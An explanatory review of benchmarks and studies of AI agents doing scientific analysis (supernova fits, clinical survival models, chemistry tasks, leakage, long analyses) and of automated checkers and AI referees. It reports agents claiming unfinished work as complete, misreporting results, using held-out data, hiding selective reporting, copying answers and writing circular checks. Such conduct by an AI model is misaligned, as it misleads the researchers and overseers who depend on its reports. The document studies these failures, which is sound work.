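For the four inference tasks, Rawat and Flek used CMBAgent's longer workflow, in which agents plan, criticise and retry. They ran each task five times with the system's default models, which they don't name, referring readers to its code repository instead.

In the first task, the agent fitted a model of the expanding universe to Union2.1, a catalogue of type Ia supernovae. These exploding stars all have nearly the same true brightness, so the fainter they look, the farther away they are. The model has two unknowns, the Hubble constant H₀ (how fast the universe expands today) and Ω_Λ (the share of dark energy).

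Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a smaller number means brighter. A supernova with true brightness M at distance d has the observed brightness

m = M + 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs).

In the model, the distance is d = (c/H₀) × g(z, Ω_Λ), where c is the speed of light, z is the redshift (how much the expansion has stretched the light) and g is a known function. Combining the two equations gives

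m = (M − 5 log₁₀ H₀) + 5 log₁₀ g(z, Ω_Λ) + constant.

Ω_Λ affects how brightness changes with redshift, so the data can determine it. But M and H₀ appear only together, in the first bracket. Raising H₀ from 70 to 73 has the same effect as making every supernova 0.09 magnitudes brighter. To find H₀, somebody has to measure M separately, for example from supernovae in galaxies whose distances are already known.

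In a typical run, the agent reported Ω_Λ = 0.722 ± 0.019, which agrees with the published 0.720 ± 0.020. It also reported H₀ = 69.99 ± 0.34 km/s per megaparsec and presented it as equally reliable. The agent didn't warn in any run that the supernovae can't determine H₀. The task still scored 0.97 out of 1 because the score covers only Ω_Λ.

Rawat and Flek criticise the agent for adding H₀ to the fit without permission, but the prompt in their appendix asks for both parameters. The agent did what the user wanted, but it made the mistake of not warning them. Rawat and Flek also attribute the H₀ result to the agent's starting assumption that any value from 50 to 90 was equally likely. That distribution has a mean of 70, but its standard deviation is about 11.5 (40/√12), 34 times the reported uncertainty.

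The narrow result more likely comes from the data file, which lists distances. Whoever calculated them from brightness had to assume a value for M. That assumption implies a value of H₀, which the fit recovers. The agent would then have presented an assumption in its input as a new measurement.

Widening the permitted range is a common way to test whether a result depends on the starting assumption, but here it would change almost nothing, and the result would pass. A metamorphic test would work better. If a program adds 0.1 magnitudes to every distance in the file, Ω_Λ stays the same but H₀ falls from 70 to about 66.8, which shows that H₀ depends entirely on the file's calibration. Alternatively, the agent could treat M as a third unknown, and the uncertainty in H₀ would then expand to fill the whole permitted range.

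### Good-looking fits and a doubtful grade

The second inference task was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from how fast its gas and stars orbit. A heavy, spread-out cloud of dark matter can produce nearly the same speeds as a lighter, more concentrated one, so the data constrain the mass poorly. The five runs gave masses from 10^10.0 to 10^12.9 times that of the Sun, which differ by a factor of about 800. The published value is 10^11.97. One run reported 10^12.90 with an uncertainty of only about 15%, and a concentration that Rawat and Flek call physically impossible. Its plotted curve still fitted the observed speeds acceptably, so a plot judge would probably have passed it. Comparing just two runs would often have shown that the stated uncertainty was far too small.

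The other two tasks show how much the score depends on the grader. In one, the agent had to find the mass at which the relationship between planets' mass and size changes. Rawat and Flek could not compare one run's result with the published value of 127 ± 17 Earth masses, because the run reported a logarithm of 4.94 "on an inconsistent unit scale". If this is a base-10 logarithm, the mass is about 87,000 Earth masses, or more than 270 Jupiters. If it is a natural logarithm, the mass is about 140 Earth masses, which agrees with the published value, so the run's result was probably correct but unclearly labelled.

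In the last task, four of the five runs produced no usable output. The fifth estimated the ratio between two measures of how fast stars move in distant galaxies at about 1.05. The published ratio is 1.019 ± 0.008, so the run scored zero for being 3% too high. The score falls to zero at three published standard errors, which means that even a small deviation loses all credit when the reference is precise. Five runs per task are too few to estimate an error rate, but the runs consistently lacked warnings. Only one mentioned anything like a problem (an elongated contour in a plot), and it added no caveat to its estimates.

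### Earth science: the right tool with the wrong settings

*TerraBench* separates choosing a tool from using it correctly. Its 403 tasks combine climate data, satellite images, maps and simulations, and agents can use 77 tools to solve them. One score compares the agent's tool calls with a verified sequence, and another checks whether each final value is within a set tolerance.

| Model (2026 unless noted) | Tool-use score | Values within tolerance |
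|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 48.1 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9 | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, best open-weight model | 40.0 | 5.9% |

The 84% that Kuznetsov and colleagues quote from the benchmark is the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks in which a number fell outside its tolerance (84.6% in the failure analysis). It is easy to misread as the share of all required values that the model got wrong, which is about 77%.

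Few of these were near misses. *TerraBench* also has a lenient score that gives half a point for an error of twice the tolerance, a quarter for three times, and so on. Sonnet's lenient score is 28.4, only 5.6 points above its strict one. The values it missed therefore averaged about 0.07 of a point each, so most were several tolerances away or missing altogether.

The most common tool-use mistake was passing wrong arguments, such as the wrong area, period, threshold or variable. This happened in 69.5% to 96.8% of failed tasks, depending on the model. Sonnet chose a wrong tool in only 27.5% of its failed tasks. If an agent requests the wrong area from a climate archive, a range check won't catch the mistake, because the temperatures returned are still valid. A program could compare the area and dates of the returned data with those in the request, but this wouldn't show whether the agent understood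 the request correctly.

Agents also produced little that could be checked visually, since only about 1.3% of Sonnet's tool calls made a map or plot. Some low scores reflect formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer in the wrong format, or none, in 85.1% of its failed tasks, and the scorer gives no credit for a number it can't parse.

### Clinical data: when reruns repeat the error

The agents in *TerraBench* often analysed the wrong place or period, and the corresponding mistake in medicine is to analyse the wrong patients. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published study of 7,802 eyes with a disease of the retina. They ran it 27 times between February and July 2026. The agent only proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote and carried out its own analysis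 plan in another nine, and followed a plan written by the researchers in the other nine.

One question was how long eyes took to reach a visual acuity of 70 letters on an eye chart. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs included only 5,794, because the code used a strict inequality at a boundary (such as < where the study used ≤). A majority vote among the nine runs would therefore have chosen the wrong group.

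Checking the headline result would not have revealed the error either, because the estimated median time was 2.03 to 2.04 years in all completed runs, whether or not the 184 eyes were missing. Losing 3% of the eyes had little effect here, but it could matter if the excluded patients differed from the rest. A program could find such an error by counting the eyes after each filter and testing a made-up record whose value is exactly on the boundary.

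When the researchers supplied the plan, seven of the eight completed runs included the right 5,978 eyes. However, the agent apparently included the number of injections in the statistical model in every completed run, even though the plan told it not to and explained why. In four runs, this lowered the main hazard ratio from about 1.43 to between 1.22 and 1.26. A hazard ratio of 1.43 here means that eyes starting with five more letters reached the target at a 43% higher rate. A reviewer who read only the plan would have missed this error, so Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the model formula in the code with the plan, line by line.

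Other runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075, which is the effect of a one-letter difference in starting vision instead of the usual five. This agrees with the published result, since 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44, but a doctor who assumed the usual unit would conclude that starting vision hardly matters.

The most misleading run had the highest concordance, a measure of how well a model predicts which eyes will reach an outcome first. Its concordance was 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the published study, because the agent's code had split the follow-up periods into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. A user who chose the run with the highest concordance would therefore have chosen a faulty one. The agent also reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, even though it called this finding paradoxical.

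The agent had some of the information it needed to notice its mistakes. When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the study in separate sessions without files, it recalled both the 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43. The agent didn't use these figures to question its own results. That is good in one respect, because it shows that the agent wasn't copying the published answer, but a human analyst who got 5,794 eyes would probably have asked why 184 were missing.

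This is a small study of one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. But selecting the wrong set is a common error in biology too. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of long bioinformatics analyses, the most frequent failure for every combination of model and agent program was submitting far too many or far too few results. It accounted for 25% to 71% of the failures the researchers classified. Invented or placeholder output was involved in 20% of Grok 4.3's failures, compared with at most 7% for the others.

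### Chemistry and materials: almost finished

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 tasks, mostly from chemistry and materials science. An agent has to deliver everything a colleague would need, such as code, tables, figures and a report that agree with one another. It passes a task only if it meets every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol (from July 2026) and Grok 4.6 (from August 2026) did best, each completing 20 tasks (20.6%). Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 completed 17 each. The researchers work for Apodex, whose own model completed 12 at best.

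Partial scores were much higher. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.9 out of 100. In electrochemistry, the best average was 94.9, although no model completed any of the six tasks in that field. Part of this gap arises because an agent must meet every requirement to complete a task. If a task has 20 independent requirements and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

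The grader may also explain some of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each criterion that a program couldn't check, three times over, and a task passes only if its average score is at least 99.9. If the judge gave full marks 95% of the time, a perfect submission with ten such criteria would get full marks in all 30 judgements only about 21% of the time. The judge found shortfalls in 85% to 97% of failed submissions in electrochemistry, analytical chemistry and materials, where few or no agents passed, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry, where the best pass rate was 60%. The pass rate therefore probably understates how often the science was right.

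Agents' own statements were almost no help in identifying complete submissions. In the Claude Code program, 75.5% of failed runs ended with a message that claimed completion, compared with 90.1% of passing runs. The pass rate was 14.5% among runs that claimed completion, only slightly higher than the 12.5% among all runs. Error messages weren't a warning sign either, since tools reported at least one error in 94.2% of passing runs and 80.7% of failed ones.

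Some tasks include geometric complications that occur in real measurements. In one, the agent must measure how far chemical spots moved up a plate relative to the solvent that carried them. The starting line is tilted, so the agent must measure each lane from its own starting point. Suppose a spot moved 20 mm and the solvent 80 mm, a ratio of 0.25. If the agent measures from another lane's starting point, which is 4 mm lower, it gets 24/84, or about 0.29, and might identify the wrong compound. Drawing the measured lines over the photograph would reveal this error immediately.

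### Leakage: errors that raise the score

Most errors lower a score or leave it unchanged, but leakage raises it. Leakage occurs when a predictive model gets information about the answer that it would not have in real use. For example, a model that predicts which patients will fall ill might use the results of a test that doctors order only after the diagnosis.

*LeakBench* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial patient data and test agents, some built to fail particular checks. Two agents reached an apparent score of about 0.45 for precision and recall combined, but their whole advantage came from leakage. On another common measure, all the agents scored between 0.76 and 0.86, so a user couldn't have told from those scores which ones were faulty. Separate checks for leakage, calibration and other problems revealed the faults.

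Leakage can also arise when the same person or device appears in both the training and test data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants this fault so that an agent can look up a value instead of predicting it, then uses hidden data to test whether the reported gain is real. An agent can easily create the same fault by accident. Suppose each patient has ten visits and the agent randomly assigns 20% of all visits to the test set. About 89% of patients will have visits in both sets (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the model has learned to recognise patients, it will do well in the test and much worse on new patients. Assigning all of a patient's visits to the same set prevents this.

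A reviewing agent can look for some kinds of leakage. *AdaPRA* (2026) instructs its reviewer to test whether any single column predicts the answer almost perfectly, to distrust the other agent's reported scores, and to support every objection with a number it has calculated. The column check could catch a medical test that doctors order after the diagnosis, but it could easily miss patients who appear in both the training and test sets, because no single column may look suspicious. An agent that keeps whichever version scores highest is especially at risk, because it will tend to select versions with leakage.

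### Errors that build up over a long analysis

Scientists usually ask a series of questions about their data. They may change a definition, or try a different cut-off and then go back to the earlier one, so the agent has to remember which version is in force. *LongDS-Bench* tests this with 68 analyses of about 33 requests each. In one, the agent ranks countries as markets for Netflix. One request changes the definition of a long film for that question only. A later request asks for the current top markets, but with their scores from before a penalty that was applied 12 requests earlier.

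Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 48.5% of the requests correctly, the highest share among five models from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 got 43.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.6%, Kimi K2.6 39.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32.0%. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of an analysis. Later requests depend on more of the earlier ones, so part of this drop comes from harder questions rather than from models forgetting earlier steps.

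Problems specific to long analyses caused between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of the wrong answers. The largest group was cascade errors, which were inherited from an earlier step. In other cases, the agent applied the wrong version of a definition. Agents less often forgot earlier information altogether. Even rare errors add up if nobody corrects them. If each request had a 3% chance of introducing a lasting error, only about 37% of analyses with 33 requests would reach the end without one.

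Agents also took fewer steps per request as an analysis went on, perhaps because they relied on tables they had already made. The researchers deleted all the agent's variables partway through, so that it had to rebuild them from the conversation. This slightly improved analyses that had been going badly or moderately well, and made those that had been going well considerably worse. But the researchers used the original scores both to group the analyses and as the baseline for measuring change. Scores that are low or high partly by chance tend to move toward the average on a second attempt anyway, so the result is weak evidence that deleting the variables helps.

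A safer version would keep the original session and have a second agent recalculate the final result from the raw data, using a written list of the current definitions. If the two results differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the original session is still available to consult.

### Which check could have caught which failure

The errors in these fields fall into six kinds. This table lists checks that could have caught them, given how each error arose, but the researchers did not test most of these checks.

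| Failure | Example | Could have caught it | Would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and normalisation | The CAMB curve that was 100,000 times too high | Comparing the height with a known value or a second program | Confirming that the code ran and the settings were right |
| Coordinates | Climate data for the wrong area; the tilted plate | Drawing the selected area or lines over a map or photograph | A range check |
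| Parameters that the data can't determine | H₀ from supernovae | Freeing the calibration, or shifting all distances and refitting | Widening the starting range; repeating the run |
| Leakage | The same patients in training and test data | Splitting by patient or date; testing on new data | Comparing test scores |
| Wrong population | The 184 missing eyes | Counting after each filter; testing a case on the boundary | A vote among reruns; comparing medians |
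| Lost state | An old definition still in use | Recalculating from raw data in a new session | Checking only the latest step |

Many of these checks would take an agent only seconds, but models often don't run them unless told to. In the clinical study, none of the original runs tested whether the data met the statistical model's main assumption. When Wu and colleagues asked for such tests, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. This suggests that a list of known failures for each field would be useful, though it wouldn't help with failures left off it. The PANGAEA GPT builders, for example, could have listed shifted positions, which they already knew their system couldn't detect.

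### When the reference is wrong

All these scores depend on the reference being right, and sometimes it isn't. When Wu and colleagues tested the published eye study, they found that several variables violated the assumption of its statistical model. The original code also didn't account for some of the eyes belonging to the same patient, the same kind of mistake as in the jellyfish analysis. The flipped coordinates in the reference solution for the fly experiments were also an error.

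Answer keys can be wrong even when the researchers created the data. *Argo-Bench* (2026) simulates a delivery company and asks agents which accounts it should remove. The original key listed 249, but the company had already deactivated 138 of them. An agent that named exactly the other 111 would have appeared to find only 45% of the targets. The researchers corrected the key after reading the agents' logs. The task was still hard, and the best score was 69.4, from Claude Opus 5.5, so the faulty key didn't explain most of the failures.

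A right answer can also be misleading, because the agent may not have done the analysis. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DSGym*, found that models could solve a substantial share of the tasks in existing data-science benchmarks without using the data. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited 494 runs on a set of science questions and found problems that affected the score in 67% of them. In many of the affected runs that people reviewed by hand, the agent had looked up the source and copied the answer. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), three runs identified exactly the right causes of a simulated disease, but the quality of their reasoning varied widely. Fei and colleagues judged that 43.8% of 800 research runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had reached a right result for the wrong reason. None of these agents could be relied on to reach the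 right answer with a new dataset, where there is no source to look up.

The usual way to find mistakes in a reference is to investigate each disagreement without assuming that the agent is at fault. The *LongDS-Bench* researchers did this before publication. They had OpenAI's coding agent Codex solve every task, inspected the mismatches by hand, and repaired or discarded tasks until they found no more faults. But this method can't find mistakes that the agent and the expert share. In the eye study, Claude's analysis and the reference both wrongly treated the two eyes of one patient as independent, so Claude's analysis counted as correct on that point.

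## Planted errors and expert audits: how good the checkers are

Comparing agents' analyses with expert solutions shows how often the agents are wrong. To measure how often a checker notices, a tester has to give it work with known errors, and the easiest way to get such work is to plant them. For the ten coastal stations, the tester could take a correct report with a mean of 3.5 °C, undo the conversion of the one Fahrenheit reading so that the mean becomes 6.62 °C, and pass the report to the checker. Repeating this with many reports gives the checker's recall, the share of errors it finds.

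### From 30% to 99%

The best results for automated checkers come from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026). Between January and April 2026, the two economists' project used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. They couldn't afford to have skilled people review them all, so they needed automated checkers and had to know how far to trust them.

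The first step was the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which sorts the errors a policy paper can contain into defined types. A paper might state that its data come from the US Census Bureau, that it used a certain kind of regression, and that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these statements can be false on its own, so a good checker has to test them all. Defined types also help with scoring, because otherwise a vague complaint about "the method" could count as finding almost any error.

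The benchmark then measures the share of known errors each checker finds. Its main test uses papers with one error each and covers 80 combinations of models and settings. The last column of the table shows what the results would mean if 40% of papers were initially wrong and the checker also rejected 10% of the correct ones.

| Best checker | Recall | Share of passing papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
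| First reasoning models, early 2025 | about 30% | 34% |
| February 2026 | about 83% | 11% |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 99% | 0.7% |

The 10% in the bottom row is an assumption. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the highest recall when they chose it, so the 99% recall has no false-alarm figure from the same model. That figure matters because a checker could get very high recall just by raising every objection in the codebook against every paper.

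Precision is also harder to measure than recall, because when a checker flags something other than the planted error, the flag may be a false alarm or a real mistake that was already in the paper. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which, so the economists had an expert judge the flags.

Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. The test with two errors per paper covered 18 combinations but left out some of the newest models, so it is unclear how much the best checker's recall would fall. The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable for a team to limit human review to the papers on which the checker was unsure.

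Costs have fallen even faster than recall has risen. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold within a year, and ensembles made up largely of open-weight models were especially good value. But combining checkers can also increase false alarms. If three independent checkers each find 50% of the errors and reject 10% of the correct papers, 87.5% of the errors will be caught by at least one checker, but 27% of the correct papers will also be rejected by at least one.

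### Are real errors harder to find?

CRED measures recall only for the types of error in its codebook. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim the codebook is complete and expect to revise it, much as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than an agent's own. Someone who changes a number in a finished paper may forget to update a table, a plot or the conclusion to match, and a checker can then find the contradiction without understanding the analysis. An agent usually makes its own mistakes before it starts writing, so the whole paper is consistent with them. Liu and colleagues found that agents' text matches their numbers about equally often whether the numbers are right or wrong.

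In the example of the ten stations, suppose a tester changes only the mean in the text, from 3.5 to 6.62 °C. A checker can find this error by averaging the ten readings in the table. But if an agent overlooked the Fahrenheit label, the table lists the tenth reading as 30.2 °C, so its average agrees with the text.

The 1,000 generated papers offer a good way to test how much this matters. Experts could search a random sample for errors without seeing the checker's reports, then count how many of those errors the checker had found. This would measure the checker's recall on AI systems' own errors rather than planted ones.

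Models were bad at finding real errors made by human researchers, at least in 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were correct. The other models found almost none. Across eight runs, models rarely found the same error again.

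Recall on CRED was about 30% in early 2025, so the gap between planted and real errors may not have been large for the best models of that time. But the two tests cover different fields, so an improvement on one may not carry over to the other. Current models would almost certainly beat o3 on SPOT, though we can't tell by how much from their results on planted errors.

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) also used real errors, taken from papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, and o3 again did best. Because experts were hard to recruit, language models decided whether a reviewer's objection matched the known problem. This makes the test easier to repeat, but its scores depend on a second unverified checker.

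More recent results on precision look much better. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built with GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in machine-learning papers and ignores typos, style and novelty. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2% (about 263). This figure is not directly comparable with the 6.1%, because the experts judged each reported mistake on its merits. A test with a fixed list of errors tends to count a report as false when it identifies a genuine mistake missing from the list. The study also can't give the checker's recall, since nobody knows how many mistakes the papers contain.

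### The dispute over 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, a post on X from Casey Handmer's account announced the results of a large audit of astrophysics papers done with Claude Opus 5.5. The post claimed that the audit had found "nearly 1000 major errors that got cited many times", most of them still uncorrected. The audit's website lists 872. A few days later, the computer scientist Durrett (2026) replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of the reported errors were the AI's own mistakes.

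The post mentions about 150,000 papers indexed and 50,000 audited. According to Durrett, the audit screened those 50,000 only for superficial problems, such as leftover chatbot text, plagiarism and retractions, and found very little. The 872 errors come from a closer look at 659 papers, including the 200 most cited. That averages 1.3 major errors per paper, which would be an extraordinarily high rate for some of the most closely read work in the field.

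Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few errors in papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 simulation of how the chemical composition of galaxies depends on their mass. Astronomers infer this composition from a galaxy's light using a calibration, and different calibrations give different answers. According to the audit, the simulation agreed with observations only because its authors had mixed calibrations for galaxies at different distances.

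Torrey thought that "simulations match observations" was perhaps generous, but the authors had evidence for it, so it wasn't an error. The audit's proposed correction was barely readable. It also relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each one has known uncertainties. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the 2015 paper, since he co-wrote one of the papers that the audit listed as criticising its claim.

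Durrett also disputes the fourth error on the list, which concerns a method for simulating supernovae. An explosion pushes gas outwards in all directions, and these pushes should cancel so that the total momentum doesn't change. According to the audit, the method breaks this rule because it boosts the push on each neighbouring gas element separately. If two neighbours receive pushes of +1 and −1, for example, and the method multiplies them by 1.5 and 1.2, a net push of 0.3 remains. Somebody could check whether the published method really does this by running its code and adding up the momentum. Running code couldn't settle the dispute about the 2015 paper, because it is about how strongly the authors should have worded their claim.

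The objections show that at least some of the 872 errors are doubtful, but a few examples can't show how many. The auditors could have estimated this before publishing by having specialists judge 100 errors drawn at random. If the specialists had confirmed 50, the share of real errors in the whole list would probably have been between 40% and 60%. Judging the sample would have taken much less work than the specialists will need to go through the whole list.

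AI seems to do better with mathematical papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five by hand. This is a small sample, and a checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in 20. Still, mathematics should suit such a checker, because whether a proof has a gap is a yes-or-no question that an expert can usually settle without new data.

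### Conditions instead of an answer key

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on research that nobody has done yet, where there is no published paper to correct and no expert solution to compare with. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One task was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its result becomes useless. Nine agents attempted every task and submitted a paper with its code and logs.

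The conditions became lists of specific questions about whether the work was honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. GPT-6 Astra answered these questions four times for each submission, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four answers agreed. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same submissions, the judge also had to justify each verdict in writing and cite the evidence. A human can therefore check one verdict without repeating the whole audit.

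None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the part on honesty. Many had more than one of these problems:

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper did not match the code | 90 |
| Numbers contradicted the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The agent claimed work that it had not done | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions were misleading | 21 |
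| The agent misreported results for the existing method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

A submission failed if it missed even one honesty condition, but 104 of the 114 that failed would still have done so if meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough. Lee and colleagues call all 114 "not honest", which may be too harsh for some, since an agent can also describe its code wrongly through carelessness.

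GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty conditions on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have missed mistakes in its own submissions because it would make the same mistakes when reviewing them.

Failures of completeness are less worrying. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan from before the experiments, which many journals wouldn't ask for either. The scientists' research targets were missed in 83 submissions, most of which also lacked files or records, but nobody had done the research before, so some targets may be impossible to meet. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method had missed several targets and wrote the paper around that result. Lee and colleagues criticise it for giving up too early, but readers would at least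 have learned that the method fell short.

Whenever an agent stopped, a program restarted it and prompted it to review its files, for up to five rounds or until the agent judged its submission complete. Only one of the 135 submissions was complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted a limited check as proof of something broader or had ignored evidence against its result.

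In one of these runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings. The launch script included the families at only one setting, so four planned experiments were missing. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every experiment had finished, but it took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

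### Referees that run the code

An agent that reviews another agent's paper does much better if it can run the code, judging by an experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers, mostly about small language models, and shared them on a common server. One laboratory's agents founded a journal with other agents as referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

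Referees that read only the text noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If we treat the objections to corrected versions as false alarms, the referees had a recall of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 63%. If 40% of papers were wrong before such a review, about 36% of those that passed would be wrong.

"False alarm" is slightly unfair to the referees, because the corrected versions admitted the weakness instead of removing it. The referees were right that the weakness existed, but they missed that it was no longer hidden, which an editor has to know before deciding whether to publish.

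A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). The referees could partly tell which criticisms were serious, but an author who ignored all the minor ones would have kept several false conclusions.

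Reading the code could also be very effective. When the journal ran out of credit for its referees, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One submission's program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key. Another submission gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the right answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

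These checks work because they compare a claim with something the agent can run or open. In Maier's account, agents' audits reproduced every headline number they tested from the saved files. But the files can be wrong. Agents once plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, and recalculating the plot from the same files would have reproduced the mistake. The agents were also poor at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was none.

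Checking by code had an advantage in this experiment because the agents studied programs, which another agent could run again. A referee for a study of ocean sediments can rerun the statistics but can't repeat the expedition that collected the samples.

### What the finished paper leaves out

Suppose an agent tries ten methods on a test set of 1,000 examples, and each method's true accuracy is 70%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 72.2% on average. An agent that reports only this method will appear to have made an improvement. Its paper will look the same as one from an agent that tried a single method and got 72.2%, because only the logs show the other nine methods.

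*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found this kind of selection in two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both could see test results when choosing which experiments to report, and favoured experiments with good test results even when their training or validation results were weak.

They also tested whether the systems used the test data while developing their methods. They invented a puzzle, so that no model could have seen the answers in training, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes. Then they reversed a random 20% of the test labels. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 80% on this test, and a much higher score would mean that it had seen the labels. Neither system produced such a score. But both sometimes used only part of the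 data they had received, or made up a new dataset, without mentioning it in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such problems. It classified 51% of cases correctly when given only the finished paper, which is about chance for two options, and 74% when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals require authors to submit the logs and code. That seems sensible, although an auditor that is wrong in about a quarter of cases still can't decide alone what to publish.

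Fei and colleagues found a similar improvement with newer models. They compared two automated judges with the labels three experts had given to the failures in 50 research runs. One judge was Claude Opus 5, which read each run's transcript in a single pass. The other was an agent that could open the code, logs, data and report, and could also run code.

| | Reads the transcript once | Opens the files and runs code |
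|---|---|---|
| Alarms that matched the experts' labels | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Labelled failures that it found | 63.5% | 80.7% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the files. This is probably right, but the better judge had other advantages too. It had to cover every stage of the research and cite a line number, file name or exact value for each problem it reported, and another program sent back analyses that were too thin. The researchers had used the same 50 runs to refine their list of failures, so both judges might do somewhat worse on new runs.

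Circular validation, where an agent tests a result in a way that assumes the result, is much easier to find in the files. In the fjord example, suppose an agent estimates that oxygen falls by 2 micromoles per kilogram each year. It generates artificial measurements from this estimate, fits a line to them, gets 2 again and reports that it has validated the decline. If it had wrongly estimated 5, it would have got 5 again. The exercise is a reasonable test of the fitting code, but it provides no information about the fjord.

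The paper might describe this step only as "validation on independent samples", and a referee would have no reason to object, but anyone reading the code would see that the samples came from the fitted line. Claude Fable 5's completion checker was circular in much the same way, because it compared the launched experiments with the list used to launch them.

### What human review misses and what it costs

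Human reviewers miss many mistakes, so human review is a flawed standard for automated checkers. *To Err Is Human* applied its checker to 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from three leading machine-learning outlets and reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of these are real, authors and reviewers overlooked almost four mistakes in an average paper. Many of these may not affect the papers' conclusions, but reviewers also missed the errors in SPOT, which were serious.

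Conference reviewers usually see only the finished paper, much like the model that got 51% in Luo and colleagues' experiment. People who work alongside an agent see more, but the agent can influence them, as in the experiment where practitioners chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

Experts don't always agree on what counts as a failure. The three experts who labelled runs for Fei and colleagues needed five rounds of discussion and changes to the categories before their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. They agreed more easily when a file contradicted the report than when they had to judge whether an agent had thought carefully enough.

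Checking also takes a lot of resources, now mostly people's time. In *ai checks papers for errors*, the blogger lennxa quotes a report on the Black Spatula Project, which uses AI to search published papers for mistakes. Analysing a paper cost between 15 cents and a few dollars. An expert had to check every alleged error, about 10% of which were false, and finding enough experts was the project's greatest bottleneck.

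A 10% error rate can mean that 10% of a system's alarms are false, or that the system raises false alarms on 10% of correct papers. If a system reads 100,000 papers, nearly all of them correct, and raises 100 alarms, the first meaning implies that experts waste their time on ten papers, whereas a system with the second kind of error rate would make them check almost 10,000. The report on Black Spatula seems to use the first meaning, but people often quote such figures without saying which they mean.

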